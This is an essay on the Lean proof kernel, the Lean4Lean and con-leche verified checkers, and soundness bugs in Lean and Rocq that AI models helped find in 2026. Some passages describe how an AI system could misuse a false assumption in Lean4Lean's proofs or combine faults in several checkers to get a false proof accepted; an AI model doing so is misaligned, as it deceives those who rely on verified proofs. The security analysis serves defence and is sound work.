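AI developers now deliver most of their formal proofs in Lean. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, according to the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The AI-made proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem are also in Lean. Lean's creator, de Moura, counts over 13 million lines in the Fermat formalization in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). A fault in Lean's kernel could therefore undermine more AI-made mathematics than a fault in any other checker.

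In his thesis on Metamath Zero, Carneiro called a verified checker for a kernel as complex as Lean's "nearly impossible". He has since taken on the task in a project called Lean4Lean.

### Lean's logic in outline

Like LF, the framework that Appel and colleagues used, Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a term of that type, just as 3 is a term of the type of natural numbers. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes checking a term's type as a mechanical task for the kernel. A proof of p → q is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, and modus ponens is applying that function. A proof of "for all natural numbers n, P(n)" is a function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n). The type of the result depends on the input, so logicians call this kind of logic dependent type theory.

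The abstract version of the logic in Lean4Lean has only six kinds of expression:

- a variable;
- a constant, which is the name of an earlier definition, theorem or axiom;
- an application, f a;
- a function, λx : α. e, which takes an x of type α and returns e;
- a function type, ∀x : α. β, which people write as α → β when β does not mention x;
- a universe, which is a type whose members are themselves types.

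The universe Prop contains all statements. Type 0 contains ordinary data types such as Nat (the natural numbers), Type 1 contains Type 0, and so on without end. A single type that contained all types, including itself, would lead to a contradiction, much like the set of all sets in naive set theory.

Two expressions are definitionally equal (written ≡) if they count as the same without any proof. For example, a defined name equals its definition, and (λx : Nat. x + 1) 3 equals 3 + 1. By a rule called proof irrelevance, any two proofs of the same statement are also definitionally equal. A term of type α also has every type definitionally equal to α. So the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 can be the proof that 4 = 4, and the kernel does the addition while it compares the two statements. This makes proofs short but moves a great deal of computation into the kernel.

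Inductive types supply the data. Nat has two constructors, `zero` and `succ` ("the next number"). From this declaration, the kernel generates a recursor, a constant that people use both to define functions by recursion and to prove theorems by induction. Given a value z for zero and a function s for the step from n to n + 1, the recursor obeys two equations:

```
rec z s zero      ≡  z
rec z s (succ n)  ≡  s n (rec z s n)
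```

If z is m and s adds 1 to the previous result, this computes m + n.

Every inductive declaration adds equations like these to the logic, so the kernel has to reject harmful declarations. In lecture slides, Carneiro (2025) gives the example of a type T with a constructor that turns each function from T to {true, false} into an element of T. Different functions would give different elements, so T would have at least as many elements as there are such functions, which is impossible by Cantor's theorem. Lean therefore forbids T from appearing to the left of an arrow in the type of a constructor's argument.

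This logic is strong. Werner and Carneiro showed that it is consistent exactly if standard set theory (ZFC) with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent, as Bresolin and Mamino (2026) recall in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. Inaccessible cardinals are sets too large for ZFC to prove that they exist. Bresolin and Mamino add that Lean's logic and this extended set theory prove the same formulas of second-order arithmetic, the language of natural numbers and sets of them. Dropping the axiom of choice would not make the logic weak, since Carneiro (2026) proves in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* that two universes and the law of excluded middle are enough for Lean's type theory to prove that set theory without choice is consistent.

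### The program

*Lean4Lean*, a 2026 paper by Carneiro, is the main account of the project. According to the paper, nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its entire release history. Lean 4 added fast arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and built-in access to the fields of structures, and these features brought soundness bugs. The redesign also made the old independent checkers useless. Carneiro responded by writing a new checker in Lean itself. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, so people can state and prove theorems about the checker's code in the same language.

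Lean4Lean follows the official C++ kernel closely. The project's introduction, *Lean-for-Lean*, warns that it is "not really an independent implementation" and probably shares some of the C++ kernel's bugs, so it is a poor second check on a suspicious proof. But because both programs take the same steps in the same order, a proof about Lean4Lean is also good evidence about the C++ kernel, which would be very difficult to verify directly.

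The core of the program is a large group of functions that call one another, and four of them are central:

- `inferType e` finds the type of e. Normally, it also checks that e is well-typed. A flag called `inferOnly` turns these checks off when an earlier step has already made them.
- `whnf e` simplifies e from the outside until a constructor, a λ or another final form appears. Given (λx : Nat. succ x) (1 + 1), it returns succ (1 + 1) and leaves the sum alone. (The name stands for "weak head normal form".)
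- `whnfCore e` does the same without unfolding definitions.
- `isDefEqCore s t` tries to establish that s and t are definitionally equal.

To check an application `f a`, `inferType` finds the types of `f` and `a`. It uses `whnf` to reduce the type of `f` to the form `∀x : α. β`, then `isDefEqCore` to compare the type of `a` with `α`.

Comparing types is the hardest part to make efficient. `isDefEqCore` tries quick tests first, such as whether the two expressions are the same object in memory or whether an earlier comparison already matched them. If both expressions apply the same definition, it compares their arguments. If it still hasn't found a match, it unfolds a definition and tries again. Carneiro calls the worst-case running time "galactically large" and aims only to handle proofs that people actually write, not hostile ones. The method can also fail to recognize that two expressions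 are equal, and the checker then rejects a valid proof.

The kernel also has 15 built-in functions that compute directly with binary numbers, because adding two numbers with the recursor takes one step for each unit of the second number. Using the built-in addition is sound only if the constant named `Nat.add` is addition. When a file defines `Nat.add`, Lean4Lean checks that a + 0 ≡ a and a + succ n ≡ succ (a + n). The C++ kernel does not make this check, though exploiting this would require replacing Lean's basic library, which Lean does not support. Lean4Lean omits one feature of the C++ kernel, evaluating expressions with compiled code, which Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, also avoids.

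Lean4Lean is fast enough for practical use. On a single thread of a laptop processor, it checked Mathlib and its dependencies in 58.79 minutes, compared with 44.54 minutes for the C++ kernel. Carneiro reports an overall slowdown of 20% to 50% and attributes it mainly to Lean's compiler and the way Lean represents data.

### Computations that never end

Lean normally requires a proof that a recursive function always finishes before accepting it as part of its logic. The checker can't have such a proof, because computations in Lean's type theory can run forever. Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel constructed an example, and Carneiro gives a version of it in Lean.

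Let True′ be the statement ∀p : Prop. p → p, and let id be the function that returns its input. The example needs a proof of True′, called `om`. Given any statement A and any proof a of A, `om` must return a proof of A. It could return a, but instead it converts λz. z (True′ → True′) id z, a proof of True′ → True′, into a proof of A. The function `cast` can do this conversion because A and True′ → True′ are both true, and one of Lean's axioms makes any two true statements equal.

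Now choose True′ → True′ for A and id for a, and apply the result to `om` itself:

```
om (True′ → True′) id om
  ≡  cast (λz. z (True′ → True′) id z) om
  ≡  (λz. z (True′ → True′) id z) om
  ≡  om (True′ → True′) id om
```

In the second step, `cast` converts from a type to the same type, so the kernel drops it. The last line is the same as the first, so a kernel that keeps simplifying will loop forever.

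The looping expression is a proof of True′, which is true, so it does not threaten Lean's consistency, and Carneiro's paper proof that Lean is consistent does not assume that computations end. But the expression does rule out a proof that the checker always terminates. Carneiro therefore gives the program "fuel", a number that starts at 1,000 and falls by one with each nested call to one of the four central functions. If the fuel runs out, the program stops with an error. This limit is high enough for all of Mathlib. The fuel also lets Carneiro prove facts about the four functions by induction on the amount left.

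### Connecting the code to the logic

The verification consists of an abstract definition of Lean's typing rules, a relation that links the program's data to that definition, and a specification for each function.

The abstract part defines a single relation, Γ ⊢ e ≡ e′ : α. It means that e and e′ are equal terms of type α, given a list Γ of variables and their types. "e has type α" is the special case in which e′ is e. The rule for functions, slightly simplified, is as follows:

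```
Γ ⊢ α is a type        Γ, x : α ⊢ e : β
-----------------------------------------
     Γ ⊢ (λx : α. e) : (∀x : α. β)
```

The term λx : α. e has type ∀x : α. β if α is a type and e has type β whenever x has type α.

There are six abstract kinds of expression, but the program uses twelve, including number literals, local definitions and notes for the elaborator. The relation `TrExpr` links each well-typed program expression to its abstract translations. The literal 3 becomes `succ (succ (succ zero))`, and `let x := a; e` becomes `e` with `a` in place of `x`. Access to a field of a structure is the hardest kind to translate, because the translation depends on the structure's type. Ill-typed expressions have no translation, so a type checker should establish that each expression it accepts has one.

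The specification of `isDefEqCore` is that if s and t have translations s′ and t′, and the function returns "true", then s′ ≡ t′ follows from the typing rules. The specification of `inferType` is that if it returns t for the expression e, then e and t have translations e′ and t′, and e′ has type t′. When `inferOnly` is on, this holds only if e had a translation to begin with.

Like any soundness theorem, these specifications do not rule out wrong rejections, so a version of `isDefEqCore` that always returned "false" would satisfy its specification.

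### The typing of a lambda, step by step

The function `inferLambda` handles the case of `inferType` in which the expression is a λ, such as λp : Prop. λh : p. h, the direct proof of True′.

1. The first λ has the domain Prop. `inferLambda` calls `inferType` on Prop, gets Type 0, and confirms that this is a universe, so Prop is a legitimate type. It then creates a new variable a of type Prop to stand for p.
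2. The second λ has the domain p, which is now a. The type of a is Prop, also a universe, so a is a legitimate type too. The function creates a new variable b of type a to stand for h.
3. The rest of the expression, h, is not a λ. The function replaces it with b and calls `inferType`, which returns a.
4. The function puts the variables back in front of this result and returns ∀a : Prop. ∀b : a. a. This is True′ with different names.

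The proof that `inferLambda` meets its specification follows the same steps. By induction, the calls to `inferType` with less fuel meet their specifications. In steps 1 and 2, this gives the first premise of the typing rule, that each domain is a type. The proof shows that the new variables don't clash with existing ones by maintaining the invariant that the counter for new names is higher than any name in use. In step 3, the specification of `inferType` gives the second premise, that b has type a. Applying the rule for functions twice then gives the result of step 4.

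An optimisation makes the real proof longer. Replacing a variable takes time proportional to the size of the expression, so replacing variables one λ at a time, first p, then h, and so on, would take quadratic time for a long series of λs. `inferLambda` instead replaces all the variables at once when it reaches the innermost body. Until then, it holds a body whose variables no longer refer to anything in that body. The theorem about this loop therefore also requires that wrapping the current body in all the λs passed so far gives back the original expression.

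Before step 4, the function also simplifies the result type with the helper `cheapBetaReduce`. If the type has the form (λx. c) e and c does not use x, the helper replaces the type with c. Carneiro had to prove that this replacement never changes the type's meaning.

### What the proof covers

In the 2026 paper, Carneiro reports verifying the main body of the type checker, meaning its four central functions and the functions they use. The result applies to a fixed environment, the collection of definitions, axioms and theorems that the checker has already accepted. Several parts were still missing.

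Carneiro considers adding new declarations the most significant of these. Lean accepts a theorem by checking its proof and adding it to the environment. The function that does this, `addDecl`, is necessary for any use of the kernel. For an ordinary definition, `addDecl` checks that the body has the stated type, then adds the new name and an equation between the name and the body. A complete proof would have to show that adding each kind of declaration keeps the environment well-formed. Until that is proved, the theorem covers individual type checks but not the acceptance of a whole Lean file.

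The proof also leaves out inductive types and access to structure fields. The program handles both in full, but the abstract theory doesn't yet define which equations a valid inductive declaration should produce. Some of the difficulty comes from declaring several types at once. For example, two predicates Even and Odd, defined in terms of each other, need two recursors that can call each other. Nested types, such as a tree whose branches form a list of trees, are even harder. Lean 3 translated both kinds of declaration into simple ones before they reached the kernel, and Lean 4 moved this work into the kernel for speed.

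Nobody had yet formalized the argument that the logic itself is consistent, according to the abstract of a January 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*.

### Unique typing

The result for the four functions also depends on unique typing, the conjecture that if an expression has type α and also type β, then α ≡ β. The checker needs this property to justify skipping some type comparisons. For example, suppose an earlier step has established that f a is well-typed, and `inferType`, with `inferOnly` on, finds that f has type ∀x : α. β. It then returns β, with a in place of x, without comparing the type of a with α.

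To prove this correct, we have to show that a has type α. The earlier step guarantees only that f has some type ∀x : γ. δ and that a has type γ. By unique typing, ∀x : α. β ≡ ∀x : γ. δ. A related conjecture, that equal function types have equal domains, then gives α ≡ γ, so a has type α.

Carneiro announced a pen-and-paper proof of the property on Lean's discussion forum in *unique typing* (2018) and included it in his master's thesis the following year. The property is hard to prove because typing and equality depend on each other. Typing depends on equality because a term's type can be replaced by an equal one, and equality depends on typing because proof irrelevance equates two terms only if both prove the same statement. Carneiro tried to break this circle by sorting derivations into numbered levels.

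One of the technical lemmas is wrong. The argument requires that substituting a term from level j into a derivation at level i gives a derivation at the higher of the two levels, but the result may be at level i + j. Carneiro still believes that unique typing holds, but now lists it as a conjecture. Another known approach is to write the types into every term, which makes unique typing almost obvious. But someone would then have to show how to annotate the kernel's ordinary terms, which is much the same problem.

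The error does not put Lean's soundness in doubt. The consistency proof interprets each type as a set and each term as an element of its type's set, with False as the empty set. Every typing rule respects this interpretation, so False has no proof. Carneiro's master's thesis contains a version of this argument that does not use unique typing. The gap is in the proof that the checker follows the rules, and the checker's correctness theorem depends on that proof.

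### A fault found by a failed proof

Verifying `cheapBetaReduce` exposed a soundness bug. The helper must check whether c uses x. The kernel numbers each bound variable by counting outwards to its λ, and a variable in c is "loose" if its λ lies outside c. If c has no loose variables, it can't use x.

Searching c for loose variables every time would be slow, so Lean stores a 64-bit summary with each expression, and 20 of those bits record how far out its loose variables reach. Twenty bits cannot hold a number above 1,048,575. The code checked for overflow, but handled it with `panic!`, a Lean command that prints an error message and continues with a default value, in this case 0, which means "no loose variables". Carneiro calls this the worst possible answer because it turns on every optimisation that relies on there being no loose variables.

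Carneiro describes an exploit that uses the same weakness in universe levels. Let f(ℓ) = max(0, ℓ), which always equals ℓ, and apply f 2²⁴ times (about 16.8 million) to a variable u. The result should equal u, but it is so deeply nested that its summary overflows, and Lean treats it as containing no variable. One can then derive that the expression built from u equals the one built from any other variable v, and from that derive Prop ≡ Type 0. Nat would then be a statement and the numbers 0 and 1 would be two proofs of it, so proof irrelevance would make them equal.

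Carneiro found the bug when he could not prove the theorem about `cheapBetaReduce` and worked backwards from the obstacle to a contradiction. Ordinary testing would probably have missed it, since nobody writes expressions of this kind by accident.

Lean's developers moved the error into C++ code that stops the whole program, so that nothing uses the wrong value. They also hid the definition of the summary field from Lean's logic. But the definition of the function that reads the 20 bits is still visible, and anyone can prove in Lean that its result is always below 2²⁰. Lean4Lean's verification requires the function to return the true reach of the loose variables, which has no such limit. Carneiro therefore has to assume that the two are equal, which is false as stated. The program crashes before it reaches a counterexample, but Lean's logic does not represent the crash.

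In principle, anything follows from a false assumption. An author working in good faith will use the equation only for expressions of realistic size, where it holds. The risk is greater if an AI system writes the remaining proofs, because it could use the false equation to prove any missing theorem. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, but the list would not reveal this misuse, because legitimate proofs about the checker rely on the same assumption.

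### MetaRocq

Carneiro compares Lean4Lean with the most similar project, MetaRocq, a project to verify a type checker for Rocq in Rocq. MetaRocq's developers concentrated on the proofs and have shown that their checker is sound and also complete, meaning that it accepts every well-typed term. Lean's kernel cannot be complete, because no algorithm can decide definitional equality in Lean's type theory.

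The soundness proof for MetaRocq rests on two large assumptions. The first is that computations in Rocq's type theory always end, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents anyone from proving inside Rocq. The second, which MetaRocq takes as an axiom, is that Rocq's guard checker is correct. Rocq lets users write recursive functions directly, so the kernel uses the guard checker to make sure that every recursive call receives a smaller argument. Otherwise, a "proof" of False could call itself. The guard checker is complicated and has caused soundness bugs.

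Lean has no guard checker, because a recursor can only recurse on smaller arguments. The complexity is instead in the code that generates recursors, which Lean4Lean's proof did not yet cover. Both projects therefore still lacked a proof about the part of the kernel that keeps recursion safe.

MetaRocq excludes two features of Rocq: eta-conversion, which makes λx. f x equal to f, and template polymorphism, which lets one definition of a type such as lists serve several universes. Rocq's standard library uses both, so MetaRocq cannot yet check it, though work on eta-conversion is under way. Carneiro instead began Lean4Lean by supporting all the features that Mathlib needs, and left the proofs for later.

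Lean4Lean and MetaRocq can't simply share proofs. Rocq's definitional equality does not refer to types, so MetaRocq avoids the circularity that broke the paper proof of unique typing. Lean's definitional equality has to refer to types because of proof irrelevance, since the kernel can equate two proofs only after establishing that they prove the same statement. Like Lean4Lean, MetaRocq has led to the discovery of a bug, which its developers found in Rocq while working on the seemingly trivial theorem that unused variables can be removed from the context.

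### Progress since the paper

In July 2026, Lean4Lean and the official C++ kernel both accepted the same false declaration in a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, because of a fault in how they handled nested types. Lean4Lean had copied the faulty code from the C++ kernel, and the proof about inductive types was still missing. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, writes that an attempt to finish verifying this part would have found the fault.

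Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, did not want to wait for Lean4Lean. In late July, he asked the AI model Claude to write a checker that would justify each of its steps with a small proof in set theory (Breitner 2026, *Riemann con leche*). For instance, if the checker simplified e to e′, it would also prove that both stand for the same set. The checker would then need no general correctness theorem, because every accepted proof would come with its own justification.

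This checker could process a sizeable part of Mathlib but was too slow, partly because of the same gap that unique typing would fill. Before simplifying (λx. b) a by substituting a for x in b, the checker had to establish that a belongs to the function's domain. This doesn't follow from the whole expression denoting a member of some set, so the checker had to infer the types again at every such step. Breitner calls this extra work a "certification tax".

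He abandoned the program but kept a tool from it that rebuilds any inductive type from five basic ones and proves the equations of its recursor as ordinary theorems. A verifier therefore needs to justify only the basic types.

Breitner's next checker was con-leche. Claude wrote both the program and its proof under his close supervision. De Moura describes it as the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency. Under its consistency theorem, every environment con-leche accepts has a set-theoretic model based on Carneiro's interpretation of types as sets. The theorem therefore covers the addition of declarations, which Lean4Lean's 2026 theorem does not. On Mathlib, con-leche executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel, and with eight threads it checks the library in about 100 seconds. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of checkers, lists running times of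 17.0 minutes for con-leche and 33.7 minutes for the official kernel.

The proof assumes that the set theory behind the model is consistent. It covers only con-leche's source code, so users still have to trust Lean's compiler and runtime. To reduce this dependence, Breitner had an AI translate con-leche into Rust and used a tool called Aeneas to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A compiler bug would have to affect both Lean and Rust to let a false proof past both programs.

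Users must also trust the official kernel, which checked con-leche's AI-written consistency proof. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being told to.

Lean4Lean remains useful alongside Con-leche. Con-leche's theorem ensures that accepted statements hold in a model, but it provides no direct evidence about the C++ kernel that most Lean users run. De Moura values the verification of Lean4Lean for this reason, and in October 2026 he expected it to be complete within a few months. In early December, Breitner reported rumours that the missing theory was finished but still unpublished because only AI had worked on it.

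## Faults that AI models found in the Lean and Rocq kernels in 2026

In 2026, people used AI models to search for proofs of False in Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), and the models found some in both. Lean's designers had wanted to avoid the soundness bugs that occasionally appeared in Coq. Carneiro attributes those bugs to the many interacting features of Coq's kernel. Lean's developers advertised its simpler foundations and several external checkers as reasons to expect fewer bugs.

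### Seven proofs of False in Rocq

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to look for faults in several kernels. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in Lean4Lean and none in Lean's official kernel. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, is the main external checker for Lean. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* recommends it for cross-checking the official kernel because it takes a different approach.

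The failed search for faults in the official kernel showed only that one model, with a certain amount of effort, found none. By late August, people working with AI models had found at least five ways to make that kernel accept a proof of False.

Public vulnerability databases describe several Rocq faults from this period, including three in the guard checker. If a function that never terminates gets past this checker, it can define a number equal to its own successor, which makes it possible to prove False.

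VulnCheck's *Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint Passed as a Higher-Order Argument* credits one of the three faults to Stérin and Jonathan Brossard. A recursive function can pass itself as an argument to other code, which then makes the recursive call. The guard checker unfolded the other code and detected the call if that code was an ordinary definition, but did not follow the call if it was another recursive function.

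The guard checker also mishandled recursive functions that call each other. It treated a parameter as the same in every call without checking the calls between functions, according to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026). VulnCheck's *Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint via Unchecked Cross Calls* dates this fault to Coq 8.20. Rocq 9.2.0 fixed both faults.

VulnCheck's *Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes the remaining guard fault, which still had no merged fix in August. The guard checker relied on a record of a type's recursive structure that could be wrong after a conversion between equal types. The demonstration derives a contradiction using two extra axioms, but these are consistent with Rocq's logic, so the contradiction comes from the guard checker.

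A fault in Rocq's universe checking had a simpler cause. Rocq kept two copies of the setting that turns the check on or off, but if a module turned it off locally, Rocq restored only one copy when the module ended. According to OSV's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Universe Checking State Desynchronised After Module Close*, the command that displays the setting then showed the check as on while the kernel accepted terms that violate the universe rules. Accepting such terms brings back the contradiction that universes exist to prevent.

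Users who suspect a Rocq proof usually run `Print Assumptions`, which lists the axioms and unsafe settings the proof depends on. The command shows nothing unusual for a proof that relies on the fault in functions that call each other. VulnCheck's *Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking Inlined Through Parameter Inline* describes a separate fault in the command itself. It omits the fact that someone turned off universe checking if a certain module operation has discarded the record of it. Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, rejects the file in that case.

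MetaRocq's soundness proof could not have excluded any of the three guard faults, because it assumes that the guard checker is correct.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Lean's run of kernel fixes began on July 22. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* credits Patrick Hulin with using GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to help find a fault. While checking a function's body, a kernel uses temporary variables to stand for the function's inputs, and none of them may remain in the finished declaration. Lean's kernel checked for leftover variables in definitions and theorems but not in opaque declarations, whose values it never unfolds. The fix added the missing check.

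Only a hostile metaprogram could exploit this fault. A metaprogram is code that Lean runs while it processes a file, in the same process as the kernel. A hostile one already had more direct ways to make Lean accept an invalid proof. The fault did not affect Comparator, the recommended tool for checking proofs from untrusted authors.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar, one of Candle's developers, published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that any positive whole number N eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and replacing it with 3N + 1 when it is odd. The "disproof" had no openly marked gaps, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

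*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an essay by two writers named Max and Thomas, describes Kumar's publication of the proof as a cheeky part of the launch of Kumar's company, which uses Candle. Kumar was not trying to deceive mathematicians. According to the essay, both Claude and anyone who reviewed the proof could find the trick.

According to de Moura's postmortem, on July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a small proof of False and reported it as issue #14576. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour, and Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements.

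The fault was in the code for nested types. To generate a recursor for a tree whose branches form a list of trees, the kernel replaces "list of trees" with an auxiliary type. Some types have a phantom parameter, which no field of their constructors mentions. For example, a type of measurements may be labelled with a unit that no measurement stores. Phantom parameters disappeared when the kernel created the auxiliary type. The kernel type-checked only the auxiliary type, so it did not check expressions used as phantom parameters, even if they were ill-typed. The fix type-checks these expressions too.

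Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the fault, because the elaborator already checked the same expressions. But a metaprogram can bypass the elaborator and send a declaration straight to the kernel. The kernel's soundness therefore depended on a check in untrusted code, and a separate kernel is supposed to remove that dependence.

Nanoda did check phantom parameters, but it had a fault in how it checked projections, which take a field out of a structure. Each projection records the name of the structure type it applies to, and nanoda did not verify this name. Jeremy Chen had reported the problem, and a fix had appeared a week before Gopinathan's report. The Collatz proof contained an expression that the old version of nanoda accepted, in the place that the official kernel never inspected.

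Kumar believes the timing of the two discoveries was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Breitner suggested that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs. If so, models will tend to find unrelated faults at around the same time, and attackers will have more chances to combine them.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* warned that the phantom-parameter fault could allow a false proof to pass Comparator. It advised anyone who must guard against malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. Breitner's public comparison of checkers now includes the case as a regression test. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* shows that Lean 4.28.0 accepts the invalid proof and that current versions of the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean reject it.

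### Three more routes to False

More fixes followed on August 10. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve kernel changes and describes five of them as fixes for soundness faults, including the two from July. Of the other three, one stops users from choosing names that clash with those the kernel gives its auxiliary types, and another corrects a fault in Lean's module system. The third concerns universe levels, which can be expressions with variables. The kernel failed to recognize expressions that can simplify to the level of Prop, where stricter rules apply. Of the five faults, only this one and the phantom-parameter fault affected users of Comparator.

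Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then reported three more ways to prove False, found with the company's internal models. The fixes first appeared in an August 21 patch, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)*, and then in the main September release. All three faults require deliberately constructed input, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)*, so they matter mainly to people who check proofs from untrusted sources.

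One fault came from how the kernel cached comparisons. Its test for definitional equality never wrongly matches two expressions, but it can miss a match. It might match A with B and B with C, yet fail to match A with C. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had matched, so after the first two comparisons it would also treat A and C as equal. This is correct, since definitional equality is transitive, but it made the result for A and C depend on which comparisons the kernel had already made. A crafted input used this to create a recursor whose type disagreed with its computation rule. The fix caches only the pairs the kernel has compared directly. An OpenAI agent had written two exploits based on this fault, and nanoda rejects both.

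Another fault let users extract data from a proof. The kernel must prevent this because it treats all proofs of the same statement as equal (proof irrelevance), so two proofs containing different numbers would make those numbers equal. To check whether an expression was a statement, the kernel simplified the expression's type and compared the result with Prop. If the simplification got stuck before reaching a universe, the kernel should have rejected the expression, but it treated the expression as a non-statement and skipped the safeguard. The fix requires the result to be a universe. The code for inductive types contained a copy of the old test and needed the same fix. Nanoda also accepted the false proof, while Lean's developers believe that lean4lean does not have the fault.

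The last of the three faults was in Lean's runtime. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when none remain. The count had 32 bits, and a program could make it overflow on a machine with at least 18 GB of free memory. The runtime could then free an object that the kernel was still using, and an attacker could use this to prove False. The runtime now freezes an object whose count overflows, a method borrowed from the programming language Koka. Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime were unaffected.

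Lean's developers also added defences against faults that nobody had yet found. The kernel used to install the recursors it generated without rechecking them, but it now checks that each computation rule gives a result of the expected type. For example, the rule for natural numbers reduces `rec z s (succ n)` to `s n (rec z s n)`. If faulty code left out the last argument, the result would be `s n`, a function that still needs an argument. This function is well typed, so checking only that the result has some type would miss the error.

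Two of the new precautions concern large numbers. The kernel now rejects any natural number that would take up more than 128 MB, unless the user raises the limit. Lean also requires version 6.3.0 or later of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large integers, because bugs in earlier versions could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2.

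### What a proof of the checker would have excluded

The table lists the main faults in Lean's checkers. The last column covers the hypothetical case in which someone had proved the faulty checker's source code sound, including the code that adds declarations.

| Fault | Layer | Checkers known to accept it | Would the proof have excluded it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary variables left in opaque declarations | Adding declarations | Official kernel | Yes |
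| Unchecked phantom parameters | Inductive types | Official kernel, lean4lean | Yes |
| Unchecked structure name | Projections | Nanoda | Yes |
| Levels not recognized as Prop | Universe levels | Official kernel | Yes |
| Answers that depend on earlier questions | Equality cache | Official kernel | Yes, through the code for recursors |
| Stuck type treated as "not a statement" | Projections | Official kernel, nanoda | Yes |
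| Overflowing reference count | Runtime memory | Official kernel | No |
| Errors in old versions of GMP | Arithmetic library | Official kernel | No |

The equality cache is the least obvious case. It was faulty, but it met Lean4Lean's specification for `isDefEqCore`, which requires only that the expressions are equal whenever the function returns "true". A proof would have exposed the problem only in the code that generates recursors, when the proof's author tried to show that a recursor's type and rule always agree.

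Carneiro's 2026 paper leaves three areas of Lean4Lean unproved: adding declarations, inductive types and access to structure fields. Of the faults in the table that a source-level proof could exclude, most fall in these areas. The equality cache is in the part that Carneiro verified, but its fault caused harm in the generation of recursors. Apart from de Moura's remark about the phantom-parameter fault, this comparison is an inference from Carneiro's paper and the release notes.

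The pattern is weaker evidence that verification prevents bugs than it may seem. Inductive types are hard to implement and reason about, so they would probably have more bugs and fewer finished proofs even if proofs prevented nothing. The overflow in `cheapBetaReduce` is better evidence, because a failed proof led Carneiro to find it.

No proof about a checker's source code covers the reference-count fault. Lean4Lean and con-leche are Lean programs, so when they run on Lean's runtime, they depend on the same memory management as the official kernel. The theorems about Milawa and cake_lpr extend to machine code, including the memory manager, and would rule out a fault of this type. Gopinathan had already found a memory error in Lean's runtime in April, while testing a Lean-verified compression program for *Who Watches the Watchers*. AI agents had written the program and its proofs.

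### Several independent kernels

De Moura argues that the Collatz case supports checking proofs with more than one kernel. The false proof depended on two distinct bugs in two programs, and an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected it. Lean's June slides make the related argument that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that checking with either kernel alone would miss.

This argument is strong for accidental errors. If each of two checkers wrongly accepts one bad proof in a million and their failures are independent, only one bad proof in a trillion gets past both.

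A hostile author, however, chooses bad proofs deliberately. An AI system with copies of both checkers can look for a fault in each and then try to construct one proof that exploits both. The Collatz proof exploited two unrelated faults, so using checkers with different faults is not enough protection. Adding a third checker still helps, since the attacker then needs a third fault and a proof that triggers all three. The benefit depends on how quickly users install fixes, because attackers can learn from a public bug report exactly what to try on old versions.

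Checkers can also share faults when no code was copied. Nanoda is a separate program in a different language, yet it accepted the same false proof as the official kernel when a type got stuck. This may be partly because Lean has no complete specification apart from its kernel. In the forum discussion *Lean Kernel Arena*, Breitner (2026) asked whether external checkers should reproduce every odd behaviour of the official kernel. In one early test, nanoda accepted theorems whose statements are not propositions, while the official kernel did not. This difference could not lead to a proof of False, but Bailey changed nanoda to match. Matching the official kernel makes checkers easier to compare, but it also encourages developers to treat the kernel's mistakes as rules.

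Porting code makes shared faults much more likely. Lean4lean, a close port of the C++ kernel, inherited the kernel's phantom-parameter fault but apparently not its stuck-type fault. Other checkers descend from nanoda. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental version of nanoda that skips some type comparisons. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* states that kiota, another Rust checker, is not a fork of nanoda.

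Lean Kernel Arena runs checkers on the same exported proofs, 97 of them invalid, which gives an idea of how often checkers make the same mistakes. It started 2026 with a handful of programs and listed 36 entries by late November, including checkers written in COBOL, Fortran and TeX. It ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, so a checker that accepts one ranks below a checker that accepts none but rejects many valid proofs.

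Twenty-seven of the 36 checkers accepted none of the invalid proofs, though some of them declined part of the tests. The other nine accepted invalid proofs 29 times in all, at least 24 of them on tests about inductive types or their recursors. Six checkers, written in five languages, accepted the same invalid proof about a nested type. Some of the six are versions of one program, and several of the 36 are experiments, so these figures do not measure the reliability of established checkers. But they do suggest that writing a checker in a new language gives little protection against misunderstanding a difficult rule. The tests mostly cover known problems, so a perfect score is no evidence that a checker is free of new ones.

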